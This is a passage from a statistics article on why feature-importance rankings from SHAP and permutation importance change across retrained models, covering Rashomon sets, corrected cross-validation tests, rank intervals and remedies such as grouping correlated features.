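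So high flip rates in these data came from correlation and near-equal importance together. Two uncorrelated features with exactly equal effects would also change places at random. Correlated features can change places even when their effects are noticeably different.

This combination is common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets. In 52 of them (68%), more than 10% of the models reversed the majority's order for at least one correlated pair. This happened in 35% of the data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Data sets with more features have many more pairs, though, and one unstable pair was enough for a data set to be counted, so the survey does not show that most of the ranking is unreliable in 68% of data sets.

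### The set of near-optimal models

The models that use only B or only C belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, after the effect that Breiman described. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as all the models in a class $\mathcal F$ whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of a reference model's:

$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f)]\le\mathbb E[L(f_{\mathrm{ref}})]+\varepsilon\bigr\}$$

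In the linear example, if the reference is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is .01 (1% of that model's error), a correlation of .98 lets the weight shift between B and C until the model uses only one of them. With uncorrelated features, both weights have to stay between .43 and .57.

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by dividing its loss after scrambling that feature by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the set of near-optimal models. If the ranges for B and C do not overlap, no near-optimal model reverses their order. If they do overlap, a reversal is possible but not certain, because the extremes may come from different models.

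They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Since they could not inspect the model, they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. That conclusion depends on the class containing at least one good model that relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

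The set of good models also changes with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one data set of 124 rows and found every near-optimal model for each sample. The number of these models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −.1 to .33 across the models, which suggests that a good model can ignore it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from .33 to .36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

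Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the two sources of variation. For each bootstrap sample, they calculate the share of good models that give a feature an importance of at most some value $k$, then average this share over the samples. Repeating this for every $k$ gives a full distribution of the feature's importance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach because researchers who each explain a single model can draw different conclusions from the same data. Its main limitation is that finding every good model is computationally practical for small decision trees but not for most other nonlinear models. Cross-validation takes much less computation, but it shows only the few good models that the training algorithm reaches.

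### An impossibility theorem

When good models disagree about B and C, any single ranking has to give something up. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it never reverses the order of two features in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

**Theorem.** If two models rank B and C in opposite orders, no ranking can be at once stable, complete and faithful to every model.

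**Proof.** A complete ranking puts either B above C or C above B, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. B is above C in the first model and below it in the second, so the ranking reverses the order in one of them. It is therefore not faithful to every model.

In the running example, the ranking "A, B, C, D" is wrong for the models from folds 2 and 4, and "A, C, B, D" is wrong for the other three.

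Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring the ranking to reproduce every difference in a model's scores. A tie between B and C would then be unfaithful too, and the contradiction would arise even without completeness. The weaker definition above makes ties a solution, and it matches how Caraker and colleagues later measure unfaithfulness, since they count only reversals.

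They checked their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof assumes only that two models order the features oppositely, and it does not involve accuracy or correlation. A separate theorem shows when the two models are equally good. Suppose that B and C are interchangeable in the population, so that swapping their columns would not change the distribution of the data. Then for any model that scores B above C, swapping its B and C inputs gives a model with the same expected loss and the opposite order. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, so for them it matters how much the swap reduces accuracy.

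The paper's quantitative results need more assumptions. To derive the ratio $1/(1-r^2)$, Caraker and colleagues added axioms that specify how boosting distributes its splits and make importance proportional to split count. Lean verifies that the formula follows from these axioms, but it cannot verify that XGBoost satisfies them. On the breast cancer data, importance per split varied between features, with a coefficient of variation of .35 for stumps and .66 for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues call the quantitative bounds order-of-magnitude predictions. They argue for their random forest result informally, outside the Lean proof.

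Which property to give up depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. If it describes one deployed model, the analyst can report that model's own ranking, which does not need to hold for other models. If it describes the training procedure or the population, it usually makes more sense to give up completeness and report B and C as tied. When two features are interchangeable, retraining often reverses their order, so any fixed order contradicts half of the models, and a tie avoids this.

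Forcing an order on correlated features can affect people directly. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason for the denial depended on which model the lender used.

### Stable predictions from models that disagree

Averaging many models can give steady predictions even when the models rank the features differently. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples of each of three clinical data sets. In one of these, from the Framingham study of heart disease (4,434 people, six predictors), one network ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors,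 while some of the others ranked them at the bottom. Yet averaging the 200 predictions gave the most stable risk estimates of the methods tested and was about as accurate as a single network.

The stability test favors the average, as Matijevic and Yau acknowledge. They measured how far each prediction was from the median prediction of the same 200 networks, and a mean is usually close to the median of the same numbers. A stricter test would compare two ensembles trained on separate patients. The single networks' predictions also varied. One trained on the full Framingham training set differed from the median by .088 on average. The study therefore shows stable averaged predictions but unstable rankings, which is a weaker result than finding that each network predicted the same risks for different reasons.

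Matijevic and Yau consider the ensemble hard to interpret because its members use the predictors differently. They instead propose a single network, penalized during training for departing from the 200 networks' predictions. This reduced the average difference from the median, to .057 on the Framingham data and from .059 to .019 on data from 40,830 heart attack patients.

A single network has one ranking, but the experiments do not show that the same method would produce the same ranking from new patients. Matijevic and Yau compared the new network's SHAP values with those of one ordinary network, and the correlations were high on the two heart data sets but only .529 on data from 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients. The ensemble is also easier to interpret than they suggest. With a shared background sample, the SHAP values of its averaged prediction are the averages of its members' SHAP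 values, so the ensemble also has one ranking.

### Whether another attribution method helps

Most software computes SHAP in a way that gives C no credit in a linear model that ignores C. Conditional SHAP instead fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the known ones, so C gets some credit because it carries information about B.

For a linear model that uses only B, with normally distributed features and a correlation of .98, ordinary SHAP gives B and C relative scores of 1 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives them .53 and .49 on the same scale. If the model uses only C instead, the two scores swap under both methods. Conditional SHAP therefore makes the scores much more stable and the near-tie easy to see, but the order still reverses, so it doesn't help a reader who sees only the ranking.

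Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility also holds for conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Their experiments do not test this because they used the shap package's interventional mode, which is not conditional SHAP. For two features with equal effects and a correlation of 0.9, that mode had a flip rate of 48%, compared with 52% for the alternative they tested.

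Permutation importance was less stable than TreeSHAP on the breast cancer data. With XGBoost models, 396 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 180 under TreeSHAP. Of those 180 pairs, 175 were unstable under both methods, so switching from TreeSHAP to permutation importance would have avoided the instability in only 5 of them.

Another option is to remove a feature, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. This avoids dividing the credit between B and C, but it can miss their importance altogether. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, accuracy will not change if correlated features can replace the one removed. B and C may then both score near zero in every fold, even if the model would be useless without the pair. Removing both at once would reveal their combined importance.

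## Averaging the folds and testing which ranks differ

The ranking "A, B, C, D" in the running example comes from averaging each feature's scores over five folds. Combining the folds another way can swap a close pair such as B and C. The averages also differ partly by chance, and it is hard to say how much because the folds' training sets share most of their rows.

### Ways of combining the folds

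The usual method averages the folds' mean absolute attributions with equal weight. Other rules summarize the same five folds differently:

| Rule | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | .268 | .258 |
| Median score | .31 | .22 |
| Mean rank | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Share of folds in the top two | 60% | 40% |

All four rules put B ahead, but B's lead is nine times as large with the median as with the mean. B leads in three of the five folds, and the median depends mostly on the majority. If fold 5 had looked like fold 4, the medians would be .20 for B and .33 for C. The median is useful when training went wrong in one fold, but it hides the disagreement when the models split into two groups, as they do here.

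Averaging ranks ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose C had scored .38 in fold 2 and .39 in fold 4. Its rank would be the same in every fold, but its mean score would rise to .278, above B's. The order of two features by mean rank can also depend on a third. Suppose a fifth feature, E, scored .25 in folds 2 and 4 and .10 in the others. E would come between C and B in folds 2 and 4, which would raise B's mean rank to 2.8 and leave C's at 2.6, putting C ahead even though neither feature's scores had changed.

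Averaging raw scores gives more weight to folds with larger attributions. If all the attributions in fold 2 were twice as large, the means would be .304 for B and .324 for C. With boosted trees, a fold can have larger attributions when its model makes more extreme predictions than the others. Dividing each score by the fold's total removes the effect. In the running example, the totals are all .99 or 1.00, so normalizing makes almost no difference. Normalizing is risky with permutation importance, where scores can be negative and the total can be close to zero.

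If all the models explain the same rows, the analyst can average each row's signed attributions over the models and then take absolute values. With a shared background sample, this gives each feature's importance in the averaged model. The ranking can differ from the usual method, which takes absolute values first, when one feature has small but consistent attributions and another has larger ones whose sign varies between models. Suppose feature E gets an attribution of .10 or −.10 on each row, with the same sign in all 15 models, while feature F gets random attributions with a standard deviation of .15. Taking absolute values first gives .10 for E and .12 for F. Averaging over the models first leaves E at .10 but reduces F to .03. The signed average is better if the analyst will deploy the ensemble, and the usual method is better for describing the individual models the procedure produces.

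Some analysts pool the attributions of all the held-out rows instead of averaging the fold means. The two methods give the same result when the folds are equal in size, but can differ when they are not, such as when each fold is a different hospital. If fold 2 held half of all the rows and the other folds an eighth each, pooling would give .235 for B and .285 for C, because it gives equal weight to every row instead of every model. Analysts who pool may also calculate a standard error from the total number of rows, which ignores the variation between models.

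Selection frequency is the share of folds in which a feature makes the list, so it depends on the list's length. A, B and C would all score 100% for a top three. The measure is more useful when the training procedure selects its own features, as in *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson's Disease Classification* by Bianco, Calomino and colleagues (2026). They used motion sensors to distinguish 51 people with Parkinson's disease from 53 without it, and ran ten-fold cross-validation three times. Each of the 30 training runs selected its own 25 to 100 features. To narrow these down to 13, the researchers considered both the mean absolute SHAP value over the folds and the selection frequency.

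When a fold drops a feature, the analyst must either count its score as zero or leave the fold out of the average. Suppose a feature scores .30 in two of five folds and the other three drop it. Its average is .12 with zeros and .30 without them, and .30 would put it above both B and C. Zero is correct if the ranking describes the training procedure, because a model does not use a feature it does not contain. Leaving out those folds favors features that enter the model only when chance makes them look strong. If the analyst reports the selection frequency, readers can calculate one average from the other, as here, where 40% of .30 is .12.

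As with stability measures, it is safer to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

### Why the average is less certain than it looks

To test whether two features differ, the analyst takes the difference between their scores in each fold and asks whether the average difference could be zero. Write $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ for these differences, and suppose that each has variance $v$ and each pair has correlation $c$. The variance of their average is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, divided by $K^2$:

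$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{Kv+K(K-1)cv}{K^2}=v\left[\frac1K+\left(1-\frac1K\right)c\right]$$

If the folds were independent, $c$ would be zero and the variance would be $v/K$. If they are correlated, the second term approaches $cv$ as $K$ grows. With $c=.5$, the variance is $.60v$ for five scores and $.55v$ for ten, and it stays above $.50v$ however many scores are averaged. Adding folds does not remove noise that the folds share, such as the effect of a sample with unusually many patients for whom B matters.

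The spread between folds does not reveal this shared noise. A shift that affects all the folds equally leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the sample variance $s^2$ of the $K$ values estimates $v(1-c)$ instead of $v$. Dividing the variance of the average by this quantity gives the correct multiplier for $s^2$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)}{v(1-c)}=\frac1K+\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The ordinary t-test uses $1/K$ alone. Improving on it requires knowing $c$, which the analyst cannot determine from the folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance for every distribution of the data.

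For the core of the proof, let $\mu$ be the true mean of the $Y_k$. The square of one value has expected value $v+\mu^2$, and the product of two different values has expected value $cv+\mu^2$. To match the variance of the average, an estimate must give the squares a total weight of $1/K$ and the products a total weight of $1-1/K$. These weights add up to 1, so $\mu^2$ remains in the result. Removing $\mu^2$ requires weights that add up to 0, so no weights can both match the variance and remove $\mu^2$.

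The full proof by Bengio and Grandvalet uses the errors on individual rows and also rules out estimates that use anything other than squares and products. Their proof is about prediction errors, but the short version above relies only on the symmetry of the folds, so it also applies to importance scores.

A data set contains only one draw of the noise that its folds share, and one draw is not enough to estimate a variance. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating cross-validation with new divisions does not help, because the rows are the same. In their simulations with linear regression and ten folds, the error from ignoring the correlations could be about as large as the variance.

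### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

A biased estimate can still be useful if the analyst makes a reasonable assumption about $c$. The most widely used assumption comes from *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003).

They considered repeated random splits into $n_{\text{train}}$ training rows and $n_{\text{test}}$ test rows. They assumed that a model's error on a row depends on the row itself and the size of the training set, but not on which rows were in it. Under this assumption, the average errors from two splits are correlated only because their test sets have some rows in common. The correlation equals the expected share of common rows, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}})$. Substituting this for $c$ gives

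$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar Y)=\left(\frac1K+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

The corrected t-test divides $\bar Y$ by the square root of this estimate and uses the t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If each model trains on 80% of the rows, the added term is .25, so the standard error never falls below half of $s$, regardless of the number of splits. Nadeau and Bengio tested the method on prediction errors by drawing 500 small data sets from a collection of 20,000 examples of letters. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. The corrected test's rejection rate was usually close to 10% or slightly lower.

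The correction is less reliable for importance scores. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) applied it to permutation importance in simulated data with 100 or 1,000 rows. They trained 15 models on random subsets of 63.2% of the rows and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the procedure's average importance. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value over 10,000 repetitions.

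| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 21–25% | 59–72% |
| Random forest | 38–43% | 86–91% |
| Decision tree | 34–56% | 81–96% |

When every model had fresh data, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time, so the shared data caused the failures. Molnar and colleagues call the correction rough but recommend it as the best approach available. They also found that coverage worsened as they retrained more models, because the intervals kept shrinking while the data stayed the same. The R package *xplainfi* offers the correction for all its importance measures, although its developers note that it is untested with some of them.

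*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) extended these simulations to mean absolute SHAP values. Uncorrected intervals again had generally poor coverage. Filling in each missing value only once lowered coverage further, because the guesses were then treated as real measurements. Multiple imputation fills in the missing values several times and adds the variation between versions to the variance. In most cases, only this method came close to the intended 95% coverage.

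The correction is less well justified for K-fold cross-validation. Its value for $c$ comes from overlapping test sets, but K-fold test sets don't overlap, so Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, applied strictly, would make $c$ zero and remove the correction. The assumption doesn't account for the training rows that K-fold models share. Analysts still use the formula with $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}=1/(K-1)$ as a rough allowance for these shared rows.

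The allowance can be much too small. If scores behaved like averages over the training rows, $c$ would be .75 with five folds. The multiplier for $s^2$ would then be 3.2 instead of .45, making the standard error 2.7 times as large. Statisticians call this version the delete-a-group jackknife. The coefficients of a linear model behave somewhat like such averages, which may explain the low coverage for linear models in the table. But if most of the variation between folds came from the seeds and the explained rows, which the folds do not share, the correction would make the standard error too large. The crossed design of folds and seeds can help show which case is closer to the truth.

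Analysts with enough computing time can avoid guessing the correlation by using another method from Nadeau and Bengio, which divides the data into two halves and runs the whole analysis separately in each. Because the halves share no rows, half the squared difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a data set half the size. Nadeau and Bengio recommend averaging this estimate over five to ten random divisions. The estimate is usually too large for the full data, which makes the test cautious. With five folds and ten divisions, the method requires 100 additional models.

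### Which features differ in the running example

A leads B by .09, .24, .05, .21 and .07 in the five folds, a mean of .132 with a standard deviation of .0867. Without the correction, the standard error is $.0867/\sqrt5=.039$ and $t$ is 3.40. With it, the standard error is $.0867\sqrt{1/5+1/4}=.058$ and $t$ is 2.27. The 5% threshold with four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so A's lead is significant only without the correction. The table shows all six pairs.

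| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Uncorrected t | Corrected t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A − B | .132 | .087 | 3.40 | 2.27 |
| A − C | .142 | .057 | 5.55 | 3.70 |
| A − D | .330 | .031 | 23.94 | 15.96 |
| B − C | .010 | .143 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| B − D | .198 | .058 | 7.57 | 5.05 |
| C − D | .188 | .086 | 4.88 | 3.25 |

The corrected tests separate D from the other three features and A from C, but they do not separate B from either A or C, whose means lie on either side of B's. A's score rises slightly in folds 2 and 4, where C's also rises but B's falls, so A's lead over C is steadier than its lead over B.

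The analyst may report this ranking:

| Rank | Features |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | A, B and C (tied group) |
| 4 | D |

A note can add that A scored higher than C, and that A came first in all five folds, as long as the second claim is limited to those folds. The ranking describes the training procedure, not the deployed model or the population.

Even this ranking depends on the correction being about right. With the multiplier of 3.2, only A and D would remain separated.

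If the analyst trains three models per fold with different seeds, the differences should be averaged within each fold, so the test still uses five values. For B and C, the three-seed table gives a corrected $t$ of 0.14. Entering all 15 differences separately would treat models trained on the same rows as independent evidence.

### Fifteen folds from one group of patients

In *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers*, Xu and Costen (2026) published intervals for SHAP values that treat overlapping folds as independent. They used data on 655 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) to predict who was cognitively normal, who was mildly impaired and who had Alzheimer's disease. They repeated five-fold cross-validation three times, trained a random forest in each of the 15 outer folds, and calculated mean absolute SHAP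 values on the held-out people. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{15}$ on either side of the mean.

The correction replaces $\sqrt{1/15}$ with $\sqrt{1/15+1/4}$. Using the t distribution as well makes the intervals about 2.4 times as wide.

| Feature | Mean importance | Published interval | Corrected interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pT217 (a form of tau protein) | .106 | ± .005 | ± .012 |
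| NfL (a marker of nerve damage) | .059 | ± .003 | ± .007 |
| GFAP (a brain-cell protein) | .024 | ± .002 | ± .005 |
| Amyloid-β 42/40 ratio | .019 | ± .003 | ± .007 |
| Copies of the APOE4 gene variant | .019 | ± .002 | ± .005 |
| Age | .018 | ± .002 | ± .005 |
| Education | .014 | ± .003 | ± .007 |
| Sex | .013 | ± .002 | ± .005 |

Xu and Costen's main conclusion, that pT217 dominates, easily holds after the correction, and NfL remains a clear second. Third place is less certain, because the published interval for GFAP lies entirely above those for APOE4 and age, but the corrected intervals overlap. The order of the last six features is therefore not established, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two features are tied. A proper test would use the differences within each fold.

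Xu and Costen are right that pooling 15 folds makes the mean more stable. But by their formula, using 30 repeats instead of three would make the intervals about a third as wide without adding any patients.

They also used an uncorrected t-test to check whether adding blood tests to three clinical scales improved accuracy. The difference was not significant ($t=1.31$), and it would remain so after the correction, which would reduce $t$ to 0.60.

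### Tests on whole rankings

Some methods test the order of many features at once. Caraker and colleagues compare every pair across models trained with different seeds. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, check how many of the top ranks are secure. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, calculate a range of possible ranks for each feature. Their results are easy to misread because they cover different sources of variation:

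| Method | Variation covered | Held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z-test (Caraker and colleagues) | Training seed | Training rows and explained rows |
| Verified ranks (Goldwasser and Hooker) | Explained rows, or sampling noise in the attribution method | Trained model |
| Rank intervals (Neuhof and Benjamini) | Usually the explained rows | Trained model |

#### The Z-test over seeds

For features $j$ and $k$, Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models on the same rows with different seeds. They divide the average difference in importance by its standard error:

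$$Z_{jk}=\frac{\bar\Delta_{jk}}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt M}$$

They call the pair unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96 in absolute value, and they require at least five models. With only five, 1.96 is too lenient, because a pair of equally important features would count as stable 12% of the time. The t threshold of 2.78 is safer.

The test needs no correction for shared rows because its result applies only to those rows, not to new data. In the crossed table of folds and seeds, B's average lead over C was .08 in fold 1 and −.10 in fold 2, and the standard deviation between seeds was about .10. If those averages held over 50 seeds, $Z$ would be about 5.5 in fold 1 and −6.9 in fold 2. The analyst would find that B clearly outranks C with the first training set, and the reverse with the second.

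A high $Z$ does not mean that individual models agree, either. In the breast cancer data, the gap between worst perimeter and worst area is about .15 standard deviations. With 171 models, even this pair would pass the test, but single models would still rank the two features in opposite orders almost half the time. The flip rate is the better measure for someone who will deploy one model.

#### Verified ranks

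Goldwasser and Hooker start with the highest-scoring feature and test it against all the others. If it passes, they test the second feature against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The procedure returns the number of verified ranks, which can be zero. A related test checks whether the top $K$ features belong in the top $K$, regardless of their order.

A feature may rank first partly by luck, so each test accounts for the use of the same scores to choose the top feature. When all the scores have the same standard error, the p-value for the first feature against the second is the same as in an ordinary two-sided test and does not increase with the number of features. The method assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed with known variances. Scores calculated on the same rows are often correlated, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests remained valid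 and somewhat conservative in their experiments.

Suppose the absolute attributions in the running example have a standard deviation of .30 and the analyst explains 50 rows in fold 1. A's lead of .09 over B then has a standard error of .06, which gives a p-value of .13, so the method verifies no ranks. With 500 rows, the standard error falls to .019 and the method verifies the whole order A, B, C, D. With 500 rows in fold 2, it would verify the order A, C, B, D. Both results are correct because each describes a different trained model. An analyst who tested only one fold could mistake its order for a general one.

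#### Rank intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini test every pair of features with a paired t-test and adjust the p-values for the number of tests. They use the results to give each feature an interval of ranks. The best rank in the interval is 1 plus the number of features significantly above it, and the worst is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it. At the 95% level, the intervals contain every feature's true rank at once at least 95% of the time, so the guarantee still holds for any feature that readers pick out afterwards.

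Neuhof and Benjamini mainly apply their rank intervals to the uncertainty that comes from choosing which rows to explain. For a model of bicycle rentals, they drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another that swapped working day and month appeared in 29.1%. Intervals based on 50 rows show this uncertainty, and they compared these with intervals based on 1,000 rows. In their simulations, the intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so the intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The coverage guarantee can fail when the attributions have very long tails.

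They also applied the method to retrained models, using 10 and then 40 random forests trained on resampled sets of 3,000 defendants' records. They computed attributions for the same 600 rows with every forest, so the variation came from training. But the method treats the models as independent, so it has the same problem as the uncorrected t-test when training sets overlap.

An analyst can combine rank intervals with the corrected t-test. In the running example, the six corrected p-values are below .001 for A − D, .007 for B − D, .021 for A − C, .031 for C − D, .086 for A − B and .92 for B − C. Holm's method, one of the two adjustments that Neuhof and Benjamini use, compares the smallest p-value with .05/6, the next with .05/5 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. They test each direction separately, which gives the same result here. Only A − D and B − D pass, because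 the p-value for A − C, .021, is above .05/4 = .0125.

| Feature | Possible ranks, each pair tested at 5% | Possible ranks, Holm's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| D | 4 | 3–4 |

After this adjustment, the five folds show only that A and B outrank D. The guarantee is approximate because it depends on the corrected t-test.

Which column to use depends on the study's purpose. For confirmatory studies, the paper on *xplainfi* recommends methods like Holm's, which limit the chance of even one false claim. For exploratory studies, it says that limiting the expected share of false claims is often enough, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. In the running example, that method accepts the same four differences as the separate tests, so an analyst doing an exploratory study may report A, B and C as a tied group above D. In a confirmatory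 study, C's place above D is not established either.

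## Making the ranking more consistent

In the running example, B and C swap ranks between folds. An analyst can average out the variation that causes this, or stop ranking the two features separately. The table lists the main remedies, from least to most effort.

| Remedy | New models | Reduces | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger background sample | None | Sampling noise in the attributions | Effects of the seed and all the rows |
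| Grouping correlated features | None | Swaps within a group | Variation in the groups' totals |
| Several seeds per fold | A few per fold | Effect of the seed | Effect of the training rows |
| Resampling the training rows | Ten to 1,000 | Dependence on a few particular rows | Peculiarities of the whole sample |
| Ensemble of varied models | About 200 | Effects of the seed and the settings | Effect of the training rows |

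### Larger background samples

How much a larger background sample helps depends on the size of the other sources of variation. For B minus C, the crossed table of folds and seeds gave a variance of .0072 from the training rows and .0106 from the seed. Suppose drawing a new background sample for each model had added another .0020. A sample four times as large would cut this to a quarter, .0005, and the total variance would fall by 8%, from .0198 to .0183.

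The benefit is greatest when the trained models already agree closely, as they did on the two large data sets that Hwang and colleagues studied.

### Ranking groups of correlated features

When B and C trade importance, their total may hardly change. Consider a linear model that gives weight $w$ to B and $1-w$ to C, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$. The sum of their attributions on a row has the standard deviation

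$$\sqrt{1-2w(1-w)(1-r)}$$

If $r$ is .98, the standard deviation of the pair's combined attribution stays between .995 and 1 for every $w$ from 0 to 1, while the standard deviation of B's own attribution is $w$. The pair's importance is therefore almost constant, even if B's share of it is arbitrary.

In the running example, the scores of B and C add up to .53, .51, .52, .54 and .53 in the five folds. When B and C are ranked as one group, the group comes first in every fold, followed by A and then D. The group's lead over A has a corrected $t$ of 9.1. With the much larger variance multiplier of 3.2, $t$ is 3.4, still above the threshold of 2.78. But the group comes first partly because it has two members. Its average per member is .263, well below A's .400, so the report should give the size of each group.

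These sums are upper limits because they add absolute values. If B raises a prediction by .30 and C lowers it by .25, the pair contributes .05, but the sum of their absolute values is .55. The analyst should add the signed attributions on each row before taking the absolute value. For permutation importance, the equivalent is to shuffle the columns of B and C together.

Adding the SHAP values in a group can also give a different result from treating the group as one feature. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 only when A, B and C are all known. Each feature gets one third, so B and C together get two thirds. If B and C enter the calculation as a single feature, they get one half. Either method works, but the analyst should not mix them.

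Caraker and colleagues recommend grouping features with an absolute correlation above .5. They suggest reporting each group's total and the flip rate within it, and telling readers to treat the members as interchangeable. That cutoff seems too low to treat features as interchangeable, because at a correlation of .5, one feature accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. It would also group mean area with mean concave points, although their order almost never changes. A better rule is to group features only if they are correlated and also swap places. The groups should be the same in every fold so that grouping doesn't add variation.

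### Several seeds per fold

In the crossed table, averaging more than ten seeds per fold brought little further benefit, because the variation due to the training rows remained.

Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models to average. As before, $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. If the scores are roughly normal, an average over $M$ independent models reverses the true order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. This is at most 5% when

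$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constant is the square of 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Caraker and colleagues call this a 5% flip rate, but two averages that each have a 5% chance of reversing the order will give different orders 9.5% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% requires a constant of 3.80.

| Gap divided by noise | Models for a 5% chance of reversal | Models for 5% disagreement |
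| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 3 | 4 |
| .50 | 11 | 16 |
| .35 | 23 | 31 |
| .15 | 121 | 169 |
| .10 | 271 | 380 |

The ratio is .15 for worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, so determining their order takes about 120 models even by the more lenient standard. If two features are exactly equal, no number of models is enough. Their averages will almost always differ anyway, so the analyst needs a rule for reporting ties.

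The analyst doesn't know the ratio in advance. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating it from five pilot models, but the estimate then has a standard error of about .45. A pair with a true ratio of .15 could easily show .6 in the pilot, and the analyst would calculate that eight models are enough when the pair needs 121.

The formula also accounts only for variation that is independent between models. Like the Z-test over seeds, it applies to one set of training rows, and another set may reverse the order.

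#### A flip rate of zero

To show that averaging works on real data, Caraker and colleagues measured how often averages of different sizes disagreed about worst perimeter and worst area. The last row of the table shows what the normal formula predicts for a ratio of .15 if every average uses new models.

| Models per average | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
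| Reported flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Predicted for new models | 49% | 49% | 47% | 43% | 35% | 25% |

The flip rate of zero at 50 models is an artifact of drawing all the averages from the same pool of 50. Every average of 50 contains the whole pool, so they all give the same ranking. Two averages of 25 share half their models on average, so 29.8% is probably too low as well. A true flip rate of zero at 50 models would also contradict the estimate that this pair needs about 120.

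#### Whether the mean is the best average

Caraker and colleagues also claim that no unbiased way of combining the models' scores varies less than their mean. In their proof, they assume that the statistical information in each score is $1/\sigma^2$, which is correct for normally distributed scores but not in general. When there are many models and the scores have a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal one, using the median takes half as many models as using the mean to get the same variance. For normal scores, it takes 57% more.

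On the breast cancer data, a test found no clear departure from normality for 412 of the 435 pairs, so the mean was a sensible choice there. The lasso is an exception because it often gives a feature either a substantial score or none.

#### Adding models only where needed

Caraker and colleagues propose a procedure that needs less computation. It starts with five models, goes up to ten if any pair of features looks unstable, and trains 25 only for borderline pairs. They estimate that it trains about 12 models per data set on average. The first step uses a screen that compares how often a single model splits on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed nearly three quarters of the unstable pairs, so it is risky to stop when the screen flags nothing. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that testing the same pairs at several stages also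 raises the chance of a false result.

### Resampling the training rows

An analyst can bootstrap the rows that one trained model explains, or bootstrap the training rows and train a new model each time. Only retraining reduces the differences between models. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with a correlation of .9, features from the same group had a flip rate of 18.7% with a single model and 18.8% after resampling the rows it explained. Averaging 25 retrained models reduced the rate to 3.7%.

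A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct original rows, so two samples overlap less than two training sets in five-fold cross-validation. Averaging over many samples helps most when a model's choice between two features depends on a few rows, because the average then reflects how often models use each feature instead of which one a single model used. If a score already behaves like a simple average over the rows, bootstrapping does little to stabilize it. In either case, drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples from 100 patients adds no data beyond those 100 patients.

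#### Stability selection

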